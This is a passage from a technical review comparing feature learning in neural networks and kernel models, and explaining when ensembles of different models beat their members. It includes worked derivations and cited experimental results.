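Here x₁ alone predicts part of the label, so training increases the weights on it. Once hidden units respond to x₁, the product x₁x₂ is easier to detect, and learning each term makes the next one easier to detect in the same way. The counting argument applies to each of the four terms separately, so with 50 inputs and 1,000 examples, a fixed kernel misses at least 53% of the staircase's variance.

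Experiments support this explanation. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compares fully connected networks with their own tangent kernels on staircase functions and on functions of a few directions in the input. With about 1,000 or more training examples, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'. For a staircase network with 2,000 units per layer, test error fell from 6.3 with 100 examples to 0.0000002 with 20,000.

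On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a wide residual network and its tangent kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples. A fixed kernel can get further with photographs, evidently because the relevant information is easier to find than a staircase among irrelevant inputs. A fixed kernel could also learn one particular staircase quickly if its designer knew the four relevant inputs in advance and gave them more weight.

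### Letting a kernel model learn its features

A kernel model can also find the relevant inputs by itself. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix M,

k(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))).

With M equal to the identity, this is a Laplacian kernel based on ordinary distance. The method has four steps:

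1. Set M to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel regression to the labels, which gives a function f.
3. Calculate the gradient of f at each training input and set M to the average of the outer products ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Return to step 2 with the new M, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

The matrix M in step 3 is the average gradient outer product. These gradients are with respect to the input, unlike those in the tangent kernel, which are with respect to the weights. A diagonal entry of M measures how strongly an input affects the prediction, and the other entries indicate which inputs act together.

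Suppose f rises by 3 for each unit of pixel A and by 0.5 for each unit of pixel B. Then M has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere, and the squared distance between two images is (3ΔA + 0.5ΔB)², where ΔA and ΔB are their differences in the two pixels. Images that differ by 1 only in pixel A are now 3 apart instead of 1, and images that differ by 1 only in pixel B are 0.5 apart instead of 1. Images that differ by 1 in A and by −6 in B are zero apart, because f gives them the same score.

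A 4 and a 9 can share most of their ink and differ mainly at the top, where the 9 is closed and the 4 is often open. If f is sensitive to the pixels there, the next round's kernel places the two digits further apart.

RFMs can also learn products of a few inputs. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) trained RFMs with a Gaussian kernel for five rounds, using the sample sizes in the table above. The RFMs learned all three products, and their matrices M were concentrated on the relevant inputs. The counting argument does not apply to RFMs because M depends on the labels.

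The gain is smaller on ordinary data. Across 121 tabular classification tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.4% for RFMs, 83.8% for the same kernel with M fixed, 82.7% for a tangent kernel and 79.4% for neural networks. Learning M added 1.6 points to a kernel that was already more accurate than the networks.

### Do the two families learn the same features?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that networks learn features in the same way. If W is a layer's weight matrix, WᵀW shows how strongly the layer responds to each of its inputs and to combinations of them. Their Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input.

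They tested this on networks that classify photographs of faces. For four tasks, such as recognising a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.970 to 0.998. On the 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Write the network as f(x) = q(Wx), where q stands for everything after the first layer's weights. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Wᵀ∇q, so the average gradient outer product is

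Wᵀ (average of ∇q∇qᵀ) W.

The weight matrix W appears on both sides, so if the average in the middle is close to a multiple of the identity, the conjecture holds for any W. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved one such case, where the later layers are random and very wide and the inputs are Gaussian.

The correlation above 0.97 is between two quantities from the same network, so it doesn't show that a kernel model learns the same features. Direct evidence comes from 12 face tasks, where Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the leading eigenvector of the network's WᵀW with that of the RFM's M and found a correlation above 0.99 each time. The two models had learned nearly the same weighting of pixels, even though the network used gradient descent on its weights and the RFM used repeated kernel regression.

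The two kinds of model can also learn the same shortcut. In one task, models had to tell airplanes from trucks, and each training and test image had a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. After reaching about 80% test accuracy, a network learned to use the star and its accuracy rose to 99.4%. An RFM also learned to use the star, and its accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. Both would presumably fail on the same images if someone removed the stars or swapped their colours.

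This evidence suggests that a fixed kernel model differs from a network largely because it doesn't learn features, and less because it uses a kernel. But the evidence is limited to the first layer. Each face image consists of 27,648 numbers, and the 0.99 refers to one direction in the space of those numbers. An RFM only reweights and mixes its inputs linearly before it applies the kernel, so it has no counterpart to a network's second or third hidden layer.

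### When gradients and weights disagree

The conjecture is also not a law. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an exact relation to replace it, the Features at Convergence Theorem. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. Let hᵢ be the input to a layer for training example i, and let δᵢ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero:

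λW + (δ₁h₁ᵀ + … + δₙhₙᵀ)/n = 0.

Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(Wᵀδ₁h₁ᵀ + … + Wᵀδₙhₙᵀ)/(nλ),

where Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. This relation holds for every layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights better at the end of training than the average gradient outer product did.

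Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that the original conjecture can fail badly, using the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and a data set in which almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output changes only with x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the average gradient outer product. But the network also has to learn x₃x₄ from the few remaining examples, and this term needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times greater, so the weight matrix is concentrated on x₃ and x₄. Its cosine similarity with the average gradient outer product was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the new relation.

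Such data are unusual, and the counterexample is only a minor problem for the RFM as a method. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues used the new relation in the RFM, average accuracy over 120 tabular data sets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the original update and 83.7% without feature learning. They also showed that for kernels based on inner products, the two updates have the same form and differ only in how they weight pairs of examples. On one arithmetic task, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional to each other.

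The theorem requires weight decay, and for most of training its right-hand side correlates only weakly with the weights. It also holds at any point where training has converged, even for a network that has memorised random labels, so it describes which features a network has but not whether they are useful on new data.

### More change does not mean better features

Göring and colleagues argue that most measures of feature learning have the same weakness. One common measure is 1 minus the CKA between the tangent kernels before and after training. If it indicated useful features, it should be higher for networks trained on real labels than for those trained on shuffled labels, which contain no pattern that generalises.

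The measure did not distinguish the two for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but it did for a network trained on staircase functions with about 3,000 examples or more. That difference disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, even though the test error hardly changed. They found a similar failure when they counted how many of the last layer's main features the output relied on.

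They therefore propose measuring feature quality as the tangent kernel's test error minus the network's. This is a sensible way to compare a network with its own kernel, although it would also count advantages from other sources, such as better regularisation, as feature quality. Their results are consistent with the separation on staircase functions, one of their own main examples, but show that the amount of change cannot substitute for a test of accuracy. By the same reasoning, a digit network's hidden layer could move far away from a Gaussian kernel during training without learning anything useful.

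### Noise and symmetry in arithmetic

Feature-learning kernel models still fall behind networks on some arithmetic tasks. In modular addition, the input is a pair of numbers from 0 to 60, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 61. When trained on half of the 3,721 pairs with clean labels, both networks and RFMs answer the other half perfectly.

In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) then trained both kinds of model on data with wrong labels or repeated pairs. With up to 32% of the labels wrong, the networks' test accuracy stayed above 80%, while the RFMs' accuracy fell sharply, and the gap reached 68 percentage points at the highest noise level. Sampling the training pairs with replacement, which left fewer distinct pairs, also hurt the RFMs much more than the networks.

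The RFM's trouble with noisy labels seems to come from how it learns features. Ordinary kernel regression was far more robust to noisy labels when Pasternak gave it random features with the right structure for modular arithmetic, or features from a network's first layer. A plausible explanation is that the RFM fits the wrong labels almost exactly, and the gradients of the fitted function then pass the errors on to M.

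Pasternak's modified version, K-Inverse-RFM, transforms the labels with the inverse of the kernel matrix before each fit, averages M over several rounds and uses a penalty 1,000 times that of the standard RFM. On average, it closed 64% of the gap to the networks on noisy labels. Because the penalty also changed, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from transforming the labels.

With a more compact encoding of the numbers, the network's first-layer features no longer closed the whole gap, because the later layers contributed something that a kernel on those features could not replace.

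RFMs can fail even with clean labels and almost all of the data. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained an RFM with a Gaussian kernel on every pair of numbers except equal ones, such as 7 + 7. The training set contained 98% of the data, but accuracy on the remaining pairs was 0%. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, accuracy rose to 98%.

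This happens because addition is symmetric. In the original training set, every pair (a, b) appears with its mirror image (b, a), and the RFM learns only that swapping the numbers leaves the answer unchanged. That rule doesn't help with 7 + 7, which is its own mirror image. Removing one pair but keeping its mirror image breaks the symmetry, and the RFM then learns the structure of addition more generally. When Tomàs and colleagues removed both pairs and their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many they removed.

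Tomàs and colleagues also started an RFM with a matrix M that already encoded the swap and trained it on a random half of the pairs. It answered a new pair correctly if and only if the pair's mirror image was in the training set. A feature-learning kernel model can therefore learn a feature that is correct but too narrow, and more training data with the same symmetry do not help. They caution that other kernels and models may behave differently on the same data, and that most data sets, including MNIST, lack this exact symmetry.

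## Why can a combination beat both its members?

A combination can beat both its members if their errors partly cancel. For squared error and for log loss, the combination's loss equals the members' average loss minus a measure of their disagreement. The combination's loss is therefore never higher than the members' average, but it can be higher than the best member's. The formula doesn't distinguish disagreement caused by different features from disagreement caused only by random starting weights.

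### Squared error

Suppose several models predict a number y, and the combination f is a weighted average of their predictions fᵢ, with non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to one. Each member's error splits into its distance from the combination and the combination's own error, fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f) + (f − y). Squaring gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f)² + (f − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f)(f − y).

If we average this over the members, the last term disappears, because the weighted average of fᵢ − f is zero. What remains is

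(f − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f)².

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call the last term the ambiguity. It doesn't contain y, so one can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. They suggest increasing it by training the members on different data or mixing completely different types of model.

For example, suppose the target is 1 and the two members predict 0.6 and 1.3. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.125. The combination predicts 0.95, which is 0.35 away from each member's prediction, so the ambiguity is 0.35² = 0.1225. The combined squared error is therefore 0.125 − 0.1225 = 0.0025.

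If the second prediction is 0.7 instead of 1.3, its squared error is still 0.09, but both models now predict too low. The combination predicts 0.65, the ambiguity is only 0.0025, and the combined error is 0.1225. This is slightly lower than the average error of the two models but higher than the second model's error.

### Averaging pre-output activations

Lu and colleagues combined a network and a kernel model by adding their weighted pre-output activations. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the probabilities the two models give to class j, and let the weights u and v sum to one. Each probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the softmax of the combined scores is

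pⱼ = aⱼᵘbⱼᵛ / Z,

where Z is the sum of aⱼᵘbⱼᵛ over all classes. Averaging scores therefore gives a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. The log loss, −log of the probability of the true class c, becomes

−log p_c = u(−log a_c) + v(−log b_c) + log Z.

The term log Z measures disagreement. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to a, the sum of pⱼ log(pⱼ/aⱼ), is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weighted average of the divergences from p to the two members is the sum over classes of

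pⱼ(log pⱼ − u log aⱼ − v log bⱼ).

By the definition of p, the bracket equals −log Z for every class, and the pⱼ sum to one, so the whole sum is −log Z. Hence

combined log loss = average log loss − average KL divergence from the combination to its members.

*Combining Predictors*, a thesis on ensembles, uses this version, which its author developed with Krogh.

A combination can even be right when both members are wrong. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one:

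| Probability | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Scores averaged | 0.587 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Probabilities averaged | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

Each model's top class has a low probability under the other model, and both rank the true class second. Averaging the scores gives the true class a probability of 0.59. The log loss falls from 0.80 to 0.53, and the difference of 0.27 is the average KL divergence. The accuracy of averaged scores can therefore exceed the share of images that at least one model classifies correctly.

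Averaging the probabilities also gives the right answer here, but the log loss stays at 0.80. If class 2 were the true class, averaging probabilities would lower the average loss by 0.55, while averaging scores would again lower it by 0.27. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove that averaged probabilities never have a higher log loss than the average member, but that the size of the gain depends on the true class.

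Their theory covers a broad family of losses, each with its own way of averaging predictions. Squared error uses the ordinary mean, and log loss uses the normalised geometric mean. In every case, the combination's loss equals its members' average loss minus a disagreement term that doesn't involve the labels.

Error rates have no such formula. Suppose three models vote on ten two-class images, and each model is right on six. If exactly two models are right on each of nine images, the vote is right on nine. If all three are right on four images and only one is right on each of the other six, the vote is right on only four. The models disagree in both cases, but in the second the majority outvotes the model with the right answer. Wood and colleagues prove that for error rates, the gain over the average member always depends on the labels, whatever the combination rule.

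### When a weaker partner helps

Consider two predictors whose errors average zero, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r. The first predictor is the better one, so σ₁ is smaller. If the weaker one gets a weight of w, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂.

At w = 0, the slope of this expression is 2σ₁(rσ₂ − σ₁). A little weight on the weaker predictor therefore lowers the variance only if

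r < σ₁/σ₂.

With the best weight, the variance is

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − r²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

For standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the threshold is 0.91. The better predictor alone has a variance of 1.

| Correlation | Best weight on the weaker predictor | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
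| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Equal weights are riskier, because they beat the better predictor only if the correlation is below 0.81. Krogh and Vedelsby similarly conclude that, in a combination of any number of models, a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

One has to choose the combination's weights on data separate from the test set. The weaker member can always be given a weight of zero, so a combination tuned on the test set can never score worse there than its better member.

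The formula also shows when a kernel model is a better partner for a network than a second network is. Suppose the errors of two networks each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Averaging the networks gives an error variance of 0.90. A kernel model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first network's errors is less accurate, but combining it with that network using the best weights gives a variance of 0.82. If the correlation between the two networks' errors were below 0.64, the second network would be the better partner.

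Combining moderately correlated sources has recently helped language models. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) resolves disputed answers by presenting the candidates again, once in reverse order and once with only the top two. For an ensemble of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the errors of these two versions had a correlation of 0.34. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.2% when only the reversed order was added, to 80.9% with only the top two, and to 81.5% with both.

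### From variance to classification errors

A classifier's answer depends only on which side of a decision boundary an input falls. Tumer and Ghosh (1999), in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, connect this to variance. For example, along a line of images running from clear 4s to clear 9s, the ideal boundary is the point where the true probabilities of the two digits are equal. Let d be the rate at which the gap between these probabilities grows with distance from that point.

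If a model puts its boundary at a distance b from the ideal one, it gives the less likely answer for every image in between. The extra error is the area of a triangle of width b and height db, which is db²/2. Averaged over the models that training might produce, it is

(d/2) × (variance of b + squared average of b).

Averaging N models with equal variance and uncorrelated offsets divides the variance by N. The average offset shrinks only if the models' average offsets differ. If a network's boundary is on average 0.10 too far to one side and a kernel model's is 0.06 too far to the other, the combination is off by 0.02. If both are too far to the same side, the combination is off by 0.08, which is worse than the kernel model alone. No combination can remove the errors that even the ideal boundary makes, such as those on digits that could be either a 4 or a 9.

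### Random errors, systematic errors and confidence

A model's random error changes when one retrains it with new random draws, while its systematic error stays the same. Wood and colleagues separate the two for squared error and for log loss with averaged scores. The bias is the loss of a model's average prediction over all retrainings, and the variance measures how far single runs stray from that average. For a combination,

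bias = members' average bias − Δ,

where Δ measures how far apart the members' average predictions are. For models of the same type Δ is zero, so averaging reduces only the variance. For models of different types Δ can be positive, and the combination then has less bias than its members do on average.

Suppose that, over many retrainings, a network predicts 0.6 on average and a kernel model predicts 1.3, when the target is 1. Averaging many networks brings the squared error down to 0.16 but no further, and averaging many kernel models brings it down to 0.09. Averaging many models of both kinds, with equal total weight for each kind, brings it down to 0.0025. If the kernel model instead predicts 0.7 on average, the mixture only gets down to 0.1225.

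When Lu and colleagues averaged more blocks of random features on CIFAR-10, the gains soon stopped, which is expected if the remaining error was mostly systematic. Adding a network then produced a further gain. This could be because the network's systematic error was different, but the network also had its own random errors, which partly average out. To separate these two explanations, one could average ten networks, then replace five of them with kernel models. Averaging the ten networks would already have removed most of their random variation, so a further gain would point to different systematic errors.

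*Multi-Symmetry Ensembles* (2023) reports such a gain from combining two kinds of network. One kind learned representations that change predictably when the image rotates, and the other learned to ignore rotation. On ImageNet, ensembles of only the more accurate kind stopped improving at about five members, while ensembles that included some of the less accurate kind did better.

A combination can also reduce log loss just by changing how confident the predictions are. Suppose two models guess independently at random between two classes and always give their guess a probability of 0.9. Each has an average log loss of 1.20. If we average their scores, they cancel whenever the guesses differ, and both classes get a probability of 0.5. The average loss falls to 0.95, but the error rate stays at 50%. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*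 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) also uses random models to make the point that lower loss does not imply fewer mistakes.

Weights that don't sum to one also change confidence. Adding the scores of models A and B in the three-class example, instead of averaging them, raises the probability of the true class from 0.59 to 0.80 without changing the predicted class. A fair comparison of log losses therefore requires first rescaling the scores of each member and of the combination using held-out data. The members' relative scale also affects the error rate, because the model with larger scores dominates the average.

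### Averaging random features and averaging networks

Allen-Zhu and Li found that ensembles of networks work differently from ensembles of models with fixed features. They trained ten copies of each type of model separately and averaged their outputs. They also trained the sum of the copies as one large model. Finally, they trained a single new model to match the ensemble's probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation.

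| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Single model | Ten averaged | Sum trained as one model | Distilled into one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features from an untrained residual network | 18.9 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 16.9 |
| Tangent-kernel features | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 |
| Residual network, 34 layers | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| Wide residual network, 28 layers | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 (four networks) | 83.8 |

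Averaging models with fixed features helped, but training on all their features together helped more. Averaging seems to work here mainly because ten models have more features than one. Distillation can't transfer the ensemble's gain to a single model, because that model doesn't have the other models' features.

Training the sum of several networks as one model helped little or did harm, while averaging the outputs of separately trained networks added three to five points. Distilling that ensemble into a single network kept much of the gain. A single network can evidently represent many of the features the ensemble uses, but it doesn't learn them all from the labels.

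The advantage of joint training may not extend to combinations of different kernels. In *Ensembles of Kernel Predictors*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) trained one model per kernel and then learned how much weight to give each model. This beat training a single model on the uniform sum of the kernels, which is equivalent to joining their feature lists with equal weight. Their method could give poor kernels less weight, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had equal weights and differed only in their random draws.

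### The multi-view account

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain from averaging networks to the structure of the data. One can recognise a car by its wheels or its headlights, and most photographs show both. They call such data multi-view. Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. Both features of the correct class are visible in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%.

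A network trained on these images soon learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other feature, so it memorises them using their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

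For a given class, two networks learn different features half the time, and their average then recognises both. The expected test error therefore falls from 10% with one network to 5% with two and about 1.3% with four.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network and many classes. If μ is the share of images with only one view, a single network's test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, so it gets only about half of the single-view images right (*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, 2025). A large enough ensemble has an error of at most 0.01μ, and so does a network distilled from it. The ensemble gives small probabilities to the wrong classes, which reveal features that the network need not learn to fit the labels.

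Allen-Zhu and Li argue that ensembles of networks do not work by reducing variance, because accuracy differs by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between runs. This small difference rules out failed runs, but two equally accurate networks can still misclassify different images. The theory of Wood and colleagues counts such disagreement as variance, and in those terms the multi-view account explains where the variance comes from.

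This account concerns networks, so applying it to a network and a kernel model is speculative. With a fixed kernel, chance doesn't determine whether the model uses wheels or headlights. If the kernel model uses both, it can correct the network on images that show only the feature the network missed. But it would then be the more accurate of the two, unless it did worse on other images. A second network would often supply the missing feature too.

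### Evidence for and against multiple views

Some of the evidence comes from artificial Gaussian inputs, which have no separate views. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ensembles were generally no more accurate than single models on these inputs, even though accuracy varied more between runs than it did on photographs.

They also trained new networks on the intermediate features of an existing one. With all 128 channels of one layer, a single network reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an ensemble reached 81.8%. With an eighth of the channels, the single network fell to 74.9%, but the ensemble fell only to 81.7%. The layer evidently contains a lot of redundant evidence about the class. This makes multiple views plausible, but it doesn't prove that networks normally miss some of them.

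*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) looks for separate parts of an image that are each enough for a network's prediction, and finds that networks with more such parts are more accurate. This evidence is only indirectly related to the theory, because the parts belong to one image and one network, whereas the theory's features are common to a whole class.

In self-distillation, a network learns from a teacher of the same design. On the multi-view account, the student picks up the teacher's features and adds some of its own, so further rounds should keep helping. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three rounds on CIFAR-10 in twelve settings, and accuracy rose in every round in only two of them. In one setting, accuracy started at 95.57% and was 95.80%, 95.58% and 95.62% after the three rounds. This is only weak evidence against the account, because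 the changes are about as small as the differences between repeated runs.

They also object that the ensemble was always more accurate than the student distilled from it. The proof doesn't predict this gap, but it covers idealised data, and students did improve as Pham and colleagues added networks to the ensemble.

Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Their results on photographs of house numbers don't fit this well. The first student was more accurate than its teacher, 95.9% against 95.2%, but its minimum was sharper on both measures they used. So neither explanation is established for real images.

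### Should one aim for diversity?

More disagreement lowers the combined loss only if the members' average loss stays the same, and in practice that average often rises. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with an extra term in the training loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% without the reward to 70.2% with a strong one.

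Abe and colleagues attribute this to the confident, correct predictions that make up most of a large network's output. If every member gives the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. Rewarding disagreement only on the mistakes would require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. Large ensembles that predict numbers could still benefit, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

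*Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) argues the opposite. It proposes a training method that explicitly encourages diversity, and reports that this method gives better accuracy than the state-of-the-art networks it starts from. But ordinary ensembles also beat single networks, so the method should be compared with an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

Mixing different designs can add disagreement without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles, each from four existing networks. At the same average member loss, ensembles of mixed designs generally did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Choosing more accurate members helped far more, even though accurate networks disagreed less. None of these ensembles paired a network with a kernel model, so adding a kernel model might help more than adding a network of a different design.

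For kernel models, the role of disagreement changes with model size. Abe and colleagues also built ensembles of random-feature classifiers for MNIST digits, and adding features always improved the ensemble. While the classifiers were too small to fit all their training data, the improvement came from greater disagreement between them. Once they were large enough to fit all of it, adding features reduced their disagreement, and the ensemble improved because the individual classifiers got better.

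Wood and colleagues likewise advise against maximising diversity. On MNIST, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than those with 100, but performed worse. On CIFAR-10, too, switching to a convolutional network lowers the error far more than combining a fully connected network with a kernel model did.

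## Do dissimilar representations predict a gain?

A low similarity score between two models is a poor predictor of the gain from combining them. Two models can make the same mistakes even when they represent their inputs very differently, and they can make different mistakes when they share a representation. Counting the inputs on which only one model is right is a more direct test. Studies that measured both similarity and gain disagree, partly because some compared different partners for the same model on one task and others compared one pair of models across tasks. In the few experiments that combine a network with a kernel model, the kernel model's accuracy matters at least as much as how different it is from the network.

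### Why the link is not automatic

In the earlier example with two 4s and two 9s, representation X encoded only the digit, while Y also encoded stroke thickness, twice as strongly as the digit. Their linear CKA was 0.24. If the output weights on Y's stroke column are zero, the two models can still give every image the same score, in which case averaging their scores changes nothing.

The same holds for a rotated copy of a layer if the output weights undo the rotation. The copy's columns can be uncorrelated with the original's, yet every score is the same.

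Suppose two classifiers share a representation with two columns. Each column is 1 for a 4 and −1 for a 9, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. One classifier uses only the sign of the first column and the other only the sign of the second, so each is wrong on 10% of images. Combining them by using the sign of the columns' average lowers the error to 3.5%. This removes about two thirds of the errors, even though every similarity measure gives a perfect score because the classifiers' representations are identical.

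The ambiguity decomposition leads to the same conclusion. Its disagreement term contains only predictions, so hidden features matter only through their effect on predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also cites a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity in representation and similarity in function can be entirely independent.

The link between dissimilarity and gain is stronger for pre-output activations. If two models' scores match column by column, apart from a common scale and a shift per image, their answers match too, so combining them gains nothing. But different scores do not guarantee a gain, because the models may differ only in confidence or in how they rank the wrong classes.

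### Disagreement, error consistency and oracle accuracy

Three measures use the models' answers directly. The digit classifiers of Lu and colleagues made 69 and 85 errors on 10,000 test images. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of these errors the two models shared, but suppose it was 45:

| Images | Kernel model right | Kernel model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 9,891 | 40 |
| Network wrong | 24 | 45 |

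Disagreement is the share of images to which the models give different answers. Here it is at least 0.64%, and higher if they give different wrong answers on some of the 45 images they both get wrong. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) counts only the images that exactly one model gets right, and calls their share error inconsistency, which is 0.64% here.

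Two very accurate models rarely disagree, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce. The two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 99.36% of the images. With independent errors, one would expect 0.9931 × 0.9915 + 0.0069 × 0.0085, or 98.47%. Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, is then

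κ = (99.36 − 98.47) / (100 − 98.47) = 0.58.

It is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors are independent.

Oracle accuracy is the share of images that at least one model gets right, which is 99.55% here. The oracle gain is its lead over the better model, or 0.24 percentage points. It equals the share of images that only the weaker model gets right, which gives a simple relation:

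oracle gain = (error inconsistency − accuracy gap) / 2.

In the example, that is (0.64 − 0.16)/2 = 0.24. A less accurate partner therefore has to disagree more to offer the same oracle gain. The actual combination made 61 errors, a net improvement of 8 images out of a possible 24.

Oracle accuracy is an upper limit only for rules that pick one of the models' answers, although researchers often describe it as the limit for combining predictions in general. Averaged scores can be right when both models are wrong, as the earlier example with three classes showed. Oracle accuracy can also be misleadingly high, because it counts lucky guesses. Five models that guess at random among four options have an oracle accuracy of 76%, but no rule for combining their guesses can do better than 25%.

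Averaging language models' scores can fall far short of the oracle. For five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, *RE-PRESENT* reports an average accuracy of 77.7% for the best single model on each benchmark, 80.3% for averaged scores and 92.9% for the oracle, so averaging captured about 17% of the oracle gain. On the questions that divided the models most, averaging was right 54.9% of the time and the oracle 89.6%. A classifier trained to pick the most reliable model from confidence and agreement did no better than averaging, at 54.7%, so the models' responses evidently contained little information about which model to trust.

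### One pair of models on ten tasks

*The Meta-Learning Gap* (Maniar, 2025) measured the feature similarity and error overlap of two models, Hydra and Quant, and the gain from combining them, on each of ten time-series datasets with 7,898 to 1,168,774 training examples. Hydra applies groups of random filters to a series, counts the moments at which each filter responds most strongly in its group, and fits a linear classifier to the counts. Quant describes the series by its quantiles over many intervals and classifies it with decision trees. Neither is a deep network, but Hydra resembles a random-feature kernel model because its features are random and fixed.

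To measure feature similarity, Maniar found each Hydra feature's highest absolute correlation with any Quant feature, then took the median over all Hydra features. This median ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. On average the models disagreed on 21.9% of the test examples, and the oracle gain was 4.7 points.

Maniar tried six ways of combining the models. The most accurate gives Hydra's class scores and Quant's features to a new set of decision trees. It beat the better of the two models on seven of the ten data sets, with an average gain of 0.72% in Maniar's text and 0.69 points in the results table. The next table shows how three measures correlate with this gain across the data sets. The last value is calculated from Maniar's published figures.

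| Measure | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Oracle gain | 0.63 (p = 0.05) |
| Feature similarity | 0.33 (p = 0.36) |
| Correlation between the models' errors | −0.06 |

The second correlation was slightly positive, meaning that gains were slightly larger where the features were more alike. It would be negative if dissimilar features helped. With ten data sets, this result could easily be chance. Maniar estimates that a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.6 only 47% of the time.

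The result for oracle gain is also fragile. Its p-value is above the threshold of 0.017 that Maniar derives for three tests, and the correlation drops to 0.50 without the data set that has the largest oracle gain. Part of the relationship is automatic, because a combination has almost no room to improve when the oracle gain is close to zero. For example, on a data set about ice cover on lakes, where Quant alone reached 99.7%, the oracle gain was 0.14 points.

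Error correlation fails to predict a gain for a similar reason. It was lowest, at 0.14, on a data set where the two models were already 98.3% and 95.8% accurate, which left few errors for combining them to correct.

Maniar also joined the two feature lists and trained decision trees on them. These trees correctly classified 12,556 test examples that both original models had misclassified, which Maniar describes as exceeding the oracle bound. But they also got many other examples wrong, and their accuracy was below oracle accuracy on all ten data sets. On average, they were no more accurate than the better of the two original models.

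### One task, several partners

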